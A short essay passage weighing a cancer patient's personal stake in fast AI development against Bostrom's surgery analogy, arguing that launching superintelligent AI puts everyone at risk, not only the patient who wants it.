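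Pierson's high risk of cancer gives her a strong reason to want speed, which makes her preference for caution more striking. But that risk builds up over decades, and a carrier of the same mutation whose cancer has already spread may have only a year or two to live. By the break-even rule, that patient could reasonably want AI as soon as possible. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails here, because a heart patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while launching a superintelligent AI to save a dying patient would put everyone else at risk too.
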